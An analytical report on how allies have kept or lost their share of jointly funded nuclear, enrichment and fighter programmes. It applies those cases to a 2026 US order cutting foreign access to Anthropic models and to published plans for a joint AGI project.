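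Either government could therefore prevent an effective nuclear launch, and neither could carry one out alone. Britain's power came from its contribution of sites and trained crews, which the missiles needed every day. In this respect its position was closer to Russia's on the Space Station than to Canada's, because Britain had not handed over its part and left. (Some proposals for AI facilities include physical locks with a similar purpose.)

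The veto covered only the 60 missiles in Britain. If the British officer had refused to turn his key, the United States could still have attacked the same targets with bombers, submarines or missiles based elsewhere. This limit mattered less to Britain than it might seem, because a major reason it wanted the veto was that Soviet forces would probably strike back at the launch site.

No crisis tested the arrangement. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the air force had nearly all the missiles ready to begin a countdown, but neither government tried to launch one. Britain is therefore not known to have ever blocked a US decision. The evidence that Britain had effective control is still better than it is for the Quebec Agreement, because it does not depend on whether the United States would have kept its word.

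The dual key gave an ally no say over whether the missiles stayed. Turkey had a similar arrangement for American Jupiter missiles on its territory. To end the Cuban crisis, President Kennedy secretly assured the Soviet Union that he would remove them, without telling the Turkish government. The Thors were withdrawn because they stood above ground, took about fifteen minutes to launch and were easy to destroy, and because both governments had better weapons by 1963.

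Britain later declined a second chance to hold a key. When the United States based cruise missiles in England in the 1980s, British ministers said Britain could have had dual control if it had bought the missiles and supporting equipment. They chose to save the money and rely on the understanding about joint decisions. A larger financial contribution apparently would have bought Britain physical control over these missiles.

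### Why the Multilateral Force failed

The Multilateral Force was an American plan for the United States and other members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) to own and fund a nuclear missile force together. The United States raised the idea in 1960 and promoted it seriously from 1963. The main version had 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, and each ship would have a crew from at least three countries. No country was to provide more than about 40% of the force.

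The plan was aimed mainly at West Germany. American officials feared that the Germans would eventually want their own nuclear weapons if Britain and France had them and West Germany did not. By late 1964 the United States and West Germany were each expected to pay about 40% of the cost.

The United States insisted on a veto over any launch by the jointly owned force, although some of its officials suggested that a politically united Europe might one day take control of it. Other major contributors would probably have had vetoes too. With a veto, West Germany could have stopped the force's ships from firing, but it could not have stopped the United States from firing the hundreds of missiles it kept outside the force. West Germany also could not have used the missiles it had helped to buy without American consent.

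This made the plan unattractive to allies with alternatives. France was building its own nuclear force and refused to take part. Britain had arranged in December 1962 to buy Polaris missiles for its own submarines, fit them with British warheads and use them independently if its supreme national interests were at stake. In 1964 a new British government proposed a different force, built largely around existing national weapons, which slowed the talks further.

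The veto was also difficult to remove. Without it, many members of Congress would have seen the force as a way of giving Germany the bomb, and the McMahon Act's restrictions on handing over weapons still largely applied. The Soviet Union objected to German participation even with the veto, and its objections hindered a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In December 1964 President Johnson told officials to stop pressing the allies to join. An American destroyer sailed with a multinational crew until the end of 1965, but no missile ship followed.

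Historians disagree about how much West Germany wanted the force. Some describe a real German demand for a part in nuclear decisions, which Washington had to meet. Others give more weight to a group of enthusiasts in the State Department, who persuaded Bonn to support the plan and then cited its support as proof of demand. How much of the failure the American veto can explain depends on what Germany wanted. If it mainly wanted status and a place in allied discussions, shared ownership might have satisfied it, and the scheme failed because the other allies, Congress and the Soviet Union opposed it. If Germany wanted to be sure that the missiles would be launched when it needed them, the veto meant that the force could not give it that assurance.

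### What the Nuclear Planning Group gave allies

NATO turned to consultation instead. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, proposed a small committee of defence ministers in 1965, and the alliance set up the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. Allies could take part without buying ships or missiles. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy had permanent seats, and other members took turns in the remaining seats.

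The Group gave ministers information that most of them had lacked, including details of the American weapons stationed in Europe and plans for their use. It also gave them a chance to influence those plans before a crisis, but no vote over a launch. Only the president could release American warheads, and since 1962 the United States had promised to consult its allies only if time and circumstances allowed.

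Allies did affect what the Group wrote. British and German officials led the drafting of guidelines, which NATO adopted in 1969, on how the alliance might first use short-range nuclear weapons in a war. American officials generally wanted to fight longer with conventional forces before using any. Many Europeans wanted a credible threat of early use because they hoped it would deter an attack altogether and spare them a long war on their own soil. The guidelines were compatible with both views. This is some evidence that consultation changed the content of a planning document, but the document did not bind the president.

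The alliance's consultation rules also gave special weight to the views of the country whose territory the weapons would be fired from or at, and of the countries that supplied the warheads or delivery systems. A German minister could therefore expect a better hearing than a minister from a country with no weapons on its soil. But if the United States disagreed with him, it could still fire any weapon that did not need a German crew.

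## Can the host take a share of use away?

Hosts have cut off partners that had put in money and held a written claim. France never delivered the enriched uranium that Iran had lent more than $1 billion to secure. The United States kept the fighter aircraft it had promised to Turkey, although Turkey had made parts for them. In June 2026 the United States barred all foreigners from two American AI models, and its allies lost access the same day.

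### Iran's tenth of a French uranium plant

Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which contains up to about 5% uranium-235, compared with 0.7% in nature. In 1973 France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden formed a company called Eurodif to enrich uranium at Tricastin in southern France. Sweden left in 1974, and Iran took over its 10% share the following year.

Iran held this stake through Sofidif, a Franco-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif. A French state company owned the other 60% and could outvote Iran on how to use the whole 25%, so Iran's shareholding gave it very little say.

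The Shah's government lent $1 billion towards the plant in 1974 and another $180 million in 1977. In return, Iran gained the right to buy 10% of the output. The plant could supply roughly a hundred large reactors, so Iran's share would have fuelled about ten.

The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Islamic Revolution. Iran's new government cancelled much of the Shah's nuclear programme, stopped meeting its commitments to Eurodif and asked for the loan back. Eurodif and its sister companies sought damages through arbitration. In October 1979 they persuaded a French court to freeze the money France's atomic energy commission owed Iran, so Iran's loan became security for the claims against it.

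In 1982 an appeal court lifted the freeze, ruling that a foreign state's property is immune from seizure. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, reversed that decision in 1984. It held that a court may seize assets that a foreign state has committed to the commercial activity in dispute. By then Iran wanted the uranium after all and was asserting its rights as a shareholder, but France refused to deliver any.

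Iran eventually got its money back through diplomacy. France repaid $330 million in November 1986, while it was trying to free French hostages in Lebanon whose captors had ties to Iran. The two governments settled the rest in December 1991. France repaid more than $1.6 billion in all, including interest. Iran kept its indirect 10% of the company but never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

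Iran, then, did tolerably well as a lender, after a wait of twelve years, but got nothing as a user. It was partly to blame because it walked away from the contract first, and it had no working power reactor to put the fuel in until 2011. An ally that kept its side of an agreement would have a stronger claim. But with the plant in France, Iran's claim depended on French courts and the French government, as a more deserving partner's would have. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

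### Why Urenco's members kept their supply

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany chose a different arrangement when they set up Urenco under a treaty they signed at Almelo in 1970. Urenco enriches uranium in centrifuges. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and two German electricity companies own the rest.

A joint committee of the three governments supervises Urenco and decides unanimously. Urenco needs the committee's approval to share centrifuge technology with another country, and the governments must also agree on the safeguards for exports. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, each government holds a right of exclusion over the technology.

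The Dutch used this position in the late 1970s. Urenco had a contract to supply Brazil, which was buying reactors from West Germany. The Dutch parliament held up the contract because it wanted stricter safeguards on the plutonium the reactors would produce, while Britain and West Germany wanted to go ahead. The contract survived, with a condition about storing the plutonium. This is a fairly clear case of a member changing a deal its partners wanted, although Urenco has no single host to overrule.

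Each of the three countries also has an enrichment plant on its own territory: Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and, since 1985, Gronau in Germany. If one government had tried to cut off another, the second would still have had centrifuges under its own law, whereas Iran had only a contract with a plant in France.

France itself later needed the consent of Urenco's three governments to replace the original Eurodif plant with centrifuges. The original plant used up to 2,700 megawatts of electricity, and a centrifuge plant can do similar work with about 50. France had to conclude a treaty with the three governments in 2005, and it receives the centrifuges as sealed units whose design it may not study. France therefore does not control the technology in the new plant, even though the plant is on French soil. Having a plant on its own soil protects a user's supply only as long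 as the user can keep the machines running.

Urenco's consent rights have drawbacks. Britain announced in 2013 that it wanted to sell its one-third stake, but the sale required terms its partners could accept, and Britain still owns the stake. The rights also did not prevent Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, from stealing centrifuge designs in the 1970s and taking them to Pakistan, which used them to make nuclear weapons.

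### How Turkey lost its F-35s

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the United States developed with eight partner countries. Each partner paid towards development in return for a place in the programme and a chance for its companies to win work. The partners paid very different amounts:

| | Turkey | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Payment towards development | $175 million | About $2 billion |
| Planned purchase | 100 aircraft | 138 aircraft |
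| Work for its companies | More than 900 parts, including fuselage sections | About 15% of every aircraft by value |
| Say in the programme | A seat on the partners' board | A seat on the board, and influence over the design requirements |
| Aircraft it could take home | None | All those it has bought |

Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 2002. By its own account it had paid about $1.4 billion by 2019, including money for aircraft. It had also ordered the S-400 air-defence system from Russia, and American officials feared that the system's radar would collect data on how to detect the F-35. The first S-400 components reached Turkey on 12 July 2019. Five days later the White House announced that Turkey could not remain in the programme.

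The manufacturer had formally handed over Turkey's first aircraft at a ceremony in Texas in June 2018, but the aircraft stayed in the United States, where Turkish pilots were learning to fly it, and it remained there when they went home. In December 2019 Congress banned by law the transfer of any F-35 to Turkey unless it gave up the S-400, so a president could no longer readmit Turkey alone. In 2020 the US Air Force bought eight aircraft meant for Turkey.

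Turkish officials said that nothing in the partners' agreement allowed the United States to expel a member. They may have been right, but it made little difference. The partners' board decided by consensus, and under the agreement partners could settle disagreements only by consultation, not in a court or tribunal. The United States held the aircraft and could keep them. In 2021 the other partners signed an updated agreement without Turkey. President Erdoğan said that year that Washington had offered older F-16 fighters in return for what Turkey had paid.

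Supplying parts gave Turkey some protection, but not enough to prevent its expulsion. Pentagon officials expected to spend at least $500 million on finding new suppliers. They planned to stop buying from Turkish companies by March 2020 but then let existing contracts run on, in some cases into 2022, more than two years after the expulsion. The Turkish government did not order its companies to stop deliveries, so nobody knows how much disruption that would have caused. Refusing to deliver would also have ended business that Turkey wanted to keep.

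Turkey's $175 million bought it 17 years in the programme and a good deal of manufacturing work, but not the right to choose its own air defences and stay in the programme. The Pentagon estimated that Turkish companies would lose about $9 billion in future work from its removal.

### What Britain's larger contribution bought

Britain paid about eleven times as much as Turkey towards developing the F-35, and it helped set the aircraft's requirements, including those for the version that can land vertically on a ship. It still worried about depending on American permission, and in 2006 it demanded "operational sovereignty", the ability to fly, maintain and upgrade its F-35s without asking Washington each time. For this it needed technical information, especially about software, that American export-control law restricted.

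Lord Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, told a US Senate committee in March 2006 that Britain could not buy the aircraft without that information. In May President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced an agreement in principle that Britain would have operational sovereignty, and in December Drayson signed Britain up to the next phase.

Britain had already contributed $2 billion, but Drayson's threat concerned the 138 aircraft it had not yet bought. Britain's power, like Russia's on the Space Station, came from what it had yet to provide.

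Britain only partly succeeded. In 2009 an American official in the programme said that no partner, including Britain, would receive the software's source code. Britain and Australia instead share a laboratory on an American air base in Florida. It writes the mission data for their F-35s, the files that help the aircraft recognise radars and other threats.

Britain also wanted to keep the F-35's alternative engine, which Rolls-Royce was developing with the American company General Electric. In early 2006 the Pentagon proposed cancelling the engine. Britain objected, and Congress kept funding it for another five years, largely to preserve competition and American jobs. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2011.

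Israel bought F-35s as a customer, not as one of the eight partners, and won permission to fit its own electronic-warfare and communications equipment. It got more freedom in this respect than most contributors did, which suggests that operational control did not depend mainly on the size of a contribution.

Britain is still more secure than Turkey was, because its aircraft are already on British airfields and ships. The American programme office denied in 2025 that the aircraft had a "kill switch". If the United States cut off support, Britain could keep flying them until it ran short of spare parts and current data. An ally using a computing facility in the United States would have no such grace period, because the host could switch off the machines.

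### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying AI model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations in its Project Glasswing, who used it to find weaknesses in their own software.

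Three days later the US government cut off foreign access to both. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, meaning bypass its safeguards. The government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

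The US government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered the company's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic complied but objected to the order. It said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Other public models could find the same flaws. The company argued that applying that standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

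This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export, so an ally that sent its engineers to a US facility might lose access in the same way as one that logged in from abroad.

### How allies responded

Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reported that around 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had been using Mythos 5 to check systems such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals. These organisations, in countries including France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea, all lost access at the same time.

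By 15 June, Downing Street was lobbying the White House for an exemption, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). Two days later, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington had given the request "zero chance". Britain did not win an exemption even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, which was the closest any ally came to a contribution in kind.

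Other governments raised the matter at the G7 summit in Évian that week. Delegations talked with Lutnick about a "trusted partner" status that would let selected countries or companies use the most advanced American models, according to diplomats quoted in Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. President Macron warned that American AI companies would themselves suffer if Washington could cut off access overnight, Clubic reported. Prime Minister Modi of India said democracies needed unrestricted access to protect their infrastructure.

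The summit ended without an agreement. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also proposed a US-led coalition to set rules for AI, which Canada supported, but nothing binding came of it either, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). Even if the leaders had agreed on a trusted-partner status, Washington would have defined it and could have revoked it. An ally with that status would have been much like an Alaskan fisher whose permit depends on a commission's rules.

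The European Commission said that security was a shared concern and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Britain's Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect the country. None of the governments is publicly known to have taken legal action, and it is hard to see what action they could have taken, since the United States had promised them nothing.

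### How access came back

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which by its account blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often.

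Anthropic also committed to giving US officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, telling them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. None of these commitments gave allied governments anything. The Americans negotiated the terms on which allies regained access, and the allies took no part in the negotiations.

Access to Mythos 5 returned in stages. The US government approved its return to a group of American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, but Anthropic was still working with officials that day to readmit other Glasswing members, including foreign ones.

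On 12 June the United States could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off its own companies, and the harm to Americans probably added to the pressure for a quick solution. Allies would lose much of that protection once providers could sort users by nationality, because excluding allies would then do much less harm to Americans. The National Law Review advised companies to work out which of their users were foreign nationals, so a second order might be easier to apply to foreigners alone.

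If the share of the ally with 10% in the earlier example ran on separate machines under the ally's own accounts, the host could easily switch them off and lose nothing. If the host and the ally relied on the same service and the host could not separate their use, cutting off the ally would hurt the host too. But sharing a service in this way makes security harder, so a host would probably avoid it.

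### What allies have obtained since

Washington still decided who had access. By early July it was deciding which NATO members could use the models most capable of cyberattacks, Stanciuc reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026). Later that month, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organizations could use new frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approved private companies' releases.

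Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, at first only to vetted American organisations, according to Minval Politika. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that the administration asked both companies that month not to give new models to Britain's testing institute until American officials had reviewed them.

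The main agreement of the autumn concerned supply chains. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) The partners were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI depends on. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to join, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact*.

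The signatories took on duties to protect AI technology, much of it American, but the reported terms gave them no right to use American models. The "Kyoto Vision" of October had at least pledged wider access to AI tools for researchers, though it set aside no share that a government could claim.

On the day of the signing, the Commerce Department also released a new rule on advanced chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced. Its purpose was to stop China from using American chips remotely through data centres in other countries, but it also affected three countries that had just signed the declaration. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule introduced new licence requirements for chips going to several countries, including Singapore and the United Arab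 Emirates. It also disrupted Israeli chip designers, who now needed a licence to have certain chips made unless they already had approved status.

The rule imposed a licence requirement, not a ban, and it contained exceptions. It also repealed an earlier general control on exporting model weights, which the administration had already said it would not enforce. But the June order came in a letter to one company, so the repeal does not necessarily prevent another such letter. As of early December 2026, no published agreement gave an allied government access to American frontier models on terms Washington could not change alone.

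### Customers and contributors

The June order is weaker evidence about a joint project than it may seem. Allied users were Anthropic's customers. Their governments had not helped to pay for the models in return for a share of use, and no treaty entitled them to one, so the United States broke no promise by cutting off access. A government that had put tens of billions of dollars into a shared facility would have a legal claim and a stronger complaint. The host would also have to consider whether anyone would contribute to its next project if it cut that government off.

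But Iran and Turkey lost their shares despite contributing, so the difference may be smaller than allies would like. The June case also shows how quickly the host can act. Anthropic's foreign users had no warning, whereas the United States negotiated with Turkey over the S-400 for years before removing Turkey from the F-35 programme.

### Why some shares lasted

Urenco's members had plants at home, and Britain has its F-35s at home, while Iran's uranium and Turkey's aircraft never left the host's territory. Building its part of an AGI project on its own soil would help an ally, but it would still depend on chips from abroad. Noetra, a Japanese effort to build AI for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the cluster will therefore remain exposed to US jurisdiction. The United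 States would find it hard to switch off processors already running in Japan, but it could refuse to replace them.

The host's law mattered even when the partner had a good contract. French courts decided what happened to Iran's loan. Congress banned the transfer of Turkey's aircraft, just as it had earlier ended the information exchange promised in the Quebec Agreement. An American company or government department can promise an ally computing hours in good faith and then receive an order that makes delivery illegal.

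Mutual dependence protects a partner's share only if the partner can quickly turn that dependence into leverage. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines, materials and memory that the American AI industry needs. Brookings argues that this should encourage restraint on all sides, though it advises against using the supplies to apply pressure. The supplies did not prevent the June order. An order to disable a model takes effect in an afternoon, while a halt in deliveries of chipmaking machines would take months to affect American data centres and would hurt the supplier's own companies immediately.

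Partners can also lose the alternatives that would make dependence mutual. In August, Reuters reported a draft letter from the US State Department about Pax Silica, the supply-chain group behind the San Francisco Declaration. According to Brookings, the draft said that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. Brookings notes that the wording could cover an independent allied AI project as well as a Chinese one.

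Even a partner with a sound legal claim needs a ruling while the access it lost is still valuable. Iran waited seven years for its first repayment and twelve for a settlement, which was tolerable because a loan can earn interest. Models go out of date faster. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after Mythos 5. An ally that lost access to a model and won its case a year later would be entitled to a model several versions old, unless the ruling gave it time on the one the host was then using.

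## How do plans for a joint AGI project divide use and votes, and what would bind the host?

Four published plans for a joint project divide use and votes differently. Belfield's allied partnership would let allies use the models but give them no votes. The philosopher William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would give them votes and physical means of resisting a host that ignored the outcome of a vote. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would leave the work to companies and let foreigners buy shares in them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, an older proposal by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), would give one institution a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI.

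| Plan | Who contributes | What contributors get | Who votes | What would bind the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's allied partnership | The United States, allies and companies | Use of the trained models, remotely or through a licensed copy | Nobody; the United States consults the others and decides | Allies' freedom to withdraw |
| MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" | Nine founding states, then other states and companies | Profit, access to models, and the right to buy frontier chips | States, in proportion to equity, with an extra test for major decisions | Data centres abroad, off-switches and a split key |
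| Bostrom's open investment | Governments and private investors anywhere | Profit, and whatever the company sells | Shareholders, on the company's business | Property law, treaties and influential investors |
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | All signatory states | A fair share of the benefits | No voting rule | A neutral site |

No government has adopted any of these plans. MacAskill's is the most detailed, but he wrote it for a line of research he doesn't currently plan to pursue and expected many of the specifics to be wrong.

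Under MAGIC, an earlier proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues, signatories would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations outside the project. That is about a twentieth of what Belfield says GPT-4 used. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a neutral site such as Singapore, so that neither the United States nor China would be the host. They chose not to address whether states would agree to any of this. They also wanted the institution's research vetted before it was shared, even with signatories, but did not specify who would decide what to share.

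### Use without a vote

Belfield considered having states decide by consensus, by one vote each, or by a vote that gave larger contributors extra votes. He thought all three risked either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He therefore expected the US government to notify or consult its allies and then decide for itself. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, raise objections later, and leave if they were unhappy enough.

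Allies could send requests to a copy of the trained model running on the project's computers, or the project could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each allied country. The licensee could adapt the model and offer it to local users. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations elsewhere. Inspectors would check that licensees did not pass the weights on or train the model for dangerous uses.

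A licensed copy would protect an ally much better than remote access would. If Washington issued another order like the one in June 2026, a copy already running in Japan would keep working, much as Britain's F-35s would keep flying for a while. But the copy would gradually go out of date, and the United States would decide whether Japan received the next one.

Belfield also proposes building the project in stages. The partners would first pay for a pilot and, if it went well, decide whether to buy the next generation of chips and build a larger cluster. On the trends he cites, they would face that decision every one to two years. He favors stages mainly because they let the partners build trust before spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Stages would also renew the allies' bargaining power, because the host would still want their next contribution.

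Success would weaken that bargaining power, though. In a later phase, chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips first, and perhaps only, to the project. An ally that wanted to leave then would struggle to buy those chips for its own project.

### How "Intelsat for AGI" counts votes

MacAskill's nine founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. Votes follow equity, as they followed investment in the satellite organisation Intelsat:

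| Holder | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Other states and companies that buy in later | 23% | For states only |

A country outside the project is in good standing if it has not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member. Founders pay in proportion to their equity. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue. If each 1% of equity cost $10 billion, the United States would pay $520 billion, and the other eight founders would pay an average of $18.75 billion each.

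Contributing in kind does not necessarily bring members influence. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of his note, MacAskill suggests that Taiwan might get cheaper equity in return for providing chip factories, but he would deny it a founder's seat to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan could have less say over major decisions than New Zealand, despite making one of the most valuable contributions in kind.

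Ordinary decisions need more than half the votes. The United States would hold 52% even if all the equity carried votes, so it could always make these decisions alone.

A major decision, such as when to deploy a model, needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. At the start, when only the founders hold votes, the United States has 52 of 67 points, or 78%, so it meets the first requirement by itself. To meet the second, it needs five of its eight allies to agree. Any four allies can therefore block a major decision, but three cannot. The allies cannot pass anything without the United States, since they have only 22% of the votes between them.

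By the Banzhaf measure of voting power, the American vote decides the result in 93 of the 256 ways the others can vote, and each ally's vote decides it in 35. The United States would therefore have less than three times the voting power of an average ally on major decisions, although it would pay about 28 times as much. An ally that doubled its investment would gain no power over these decisions, because the test is based on the number of founders, not the money they invest.

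The count probably overstates the allies' power, because some of them may regularly vote with the United States. If three always did, four of the remaining five would have to refuse to block anything.

The allies' protection also depends on the test that counts founders, which appears in MacAskill's summary of the plan but not in the draft treaty in the note's appendix. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes, so the United States could make every major decision alone at the start, and an ally that signed it would have no veto. MacAskill may have left the test out by mistake.

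### What changes when other states buy in

The United States would no longer hold two thirds of the votes once all states together held more than 78 points of voting equity. The founders start with 67, so this would happen when non-founding states held more than 11.

That would matter a lot under the draft treaty, because the United States would then need another state's support. It would change very little under the two-test version. The United States and five average allies have about 61.4 points, which is two thirds of 92, so the United States and any five allies can pass both tests by themselves as long as states hold no more than 92 points in total. If other states bought all 23 points on offer, the total would be only 90, and all the states except the United States would together have 38, too few to pass anything. The buyers would hold about a quarter of the votes but could not change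 the result of any ordinary or major decision.

(This assumes that the eight allies hold equal stakes. If their stakes differed widely, the United States and five small allies might fall short of two thirds and need some of the newcomers.)

The newcomers would have real power only if the 10% reserved for countries in good standing also carried votes. MacAskill says that votes follow equity, but he lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, so the plan could work either way. If all 100 points carried votes, a major decision would need 66.7. The United States and five average allies would have to find another 5.3 points, either from the remaining founders or from newcomers. If the newcomers all voted together, the swings would change as follows:

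| Voter | Only founders hold votes | All equity carries votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 93 of 256 (36%) | 94 of 512 (18%) |
| Each founding ally | 35 of 256 (14%) | 36 of 512 (7%) |
| All newcomers as one bloc | None | 92 of 512 (18%) |

If the other states, more than a hundred and perhaps including China, voted as one, each founding ally would lose half its voting power without selling any equity. But they would rarely vote together, and the United States could usually find 5.3 points among them, which would leave the founding allies with roughly the power they started with.

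### Which decisions the allies could block

MacAskill's draft treaty lists nine kinds of major decision, including which company gets the contract to develop AGI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, whom to refuse membership, and whether to amend the treaty. They also include limits on the "model spec", the document that describes how the AI should behave. These limits should, for example, prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

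This list covers deployment and strategy well but safety less well. The members would need two thirds of the votes to adopt a policy that ties further development to safety measures, but the list does not include starting, pausing or resuming a particular training run. If a model behaved dangerously in a test, the American majority could apparently decide whether the policy required a pause. Four allies could still block the model's deployment, but that would not prevent it from causing harm inside the laboratory.

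The allies would not have a guaranteed share of use either, because no clause reserves computing time for them. Members receive a share of the profit, may buy frontier chips, and get the same cheap but restricted access to models as outsiders in good standing. The list of major decisions leaves out prices and the allocation of capacity, so the United States could settle both alone.

Members would also need the project's approval to train a model outside it with more than 10^27 operations. Approvals are not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could refuse a Japanese request and approve an American one. Japan might argue that this was a matter of "enforcement", which is on the list, but the draft names nobody to settle the dispute.

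MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without losing to a rival. Allies would share in that serious safety benefit. But an ally that stopped its own frontier work would depend on the project much more, and its vote would not protect its interests on price, capacity or permission to train models.

The treaty is also interim. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of the arrival of AGI, or in 2045 if that came first, and a committee of experts could rule on when AGI had arrived. At Intelsat, everyone expected the American lead to shrink before the members renegotiated. Under this treaty, the United States could have made most decisions about AGI for five years before the renegotiation, and by then the allies might have little left to bargain with.

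### Buying shares instead of seats

Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more companies, probably American, that sell shares to investors around the world. Foreign governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. He argues that investors already know how property rights and company law work, while a new international body would take years to set up.

His shares come in classes. For example, a class A share has one vote, a class B share has ten and a class C share has 1,000. Each share gives its owner part of the profit. Anyone could buy class A shares. The company might restrict classes B and C to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and reserve class C for its founding parties.

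Suppose the company issued 900 class A shares, 90 class B and 10 class C, all with the same right to profit. There would be 11,800 votes in total. An ally that bought 100 class A shares would get 10% of the profit and 0.8% of the votes. Whoever held the ten class C shares would get 1% of the profit and 85% of the votes. If the ally also held one of those ten, it would have 9.3% of the votes. An ally negotiating under this plan should therefore care more about the class of its shares than their number.

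Shareholders' votes would bind the company but not the host. The US government could still block a product, restrict exports or halt development until the company met certain standards. It already has a committee that reviews foreign investment and can cap foreigners' holdings or restrict their voting rights. Bostrom wants the government to promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell their shares.

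He also relies on self-interest. Influential Americans who owned shares alongside foreigners would lose money if the government seized the company, so they would oppose a seizure. Shared ownership protects an ally's money better than its access to the models. An order barring foreigners from a model would cost American shareholders some foreign sales, but they would still own the company and could still use the model.

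### Half the data centres abroad

Votes and shares matter little if the host can take the machines and the weights and carry on alone. MacAskill proposes three safeguards against this. The first is to keep half the project's computing power on the territory of founders other than the United States.

Under this arrangement, if the United States seized everything on its own soil, it would still lose half the computers. Belfield thought the largest training runs could use 10,000 times more computing power in 2030 than GPT-4 did in 2022, or slightly more than three times as much each year. On that trend, losing half the machines would set the host back about seven months. That would be a heavy loss in a close race with China but tolerable if the host were years ahead.

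The draft treaty allows the foreign half to be in a single country. If Canada hosted all of it, Canada would physically control half the project, and the other seven allies would depend on Canada as well as on the United States.

What each site does also matters, because developers can train a model in one place and run it for users in another. If the American half did the training and the allied half only served users, a seizure would leave the United States with the newest weights and all the machines set up for training. An ally would therefore want the treaty to divide training capacity as well as total capacity.

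Belfield would put the clusters in the United States, with the American security services in charge of protecting them. Splitting a project across countries makes it more expensive, harder to secure and harder to monitor. In an experiment he cites, developers took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train a small model across separate sites. Security is the harder problem, because each extra site gives spies another place to try to steal the weights, and MacAskill also wants protection strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing them.

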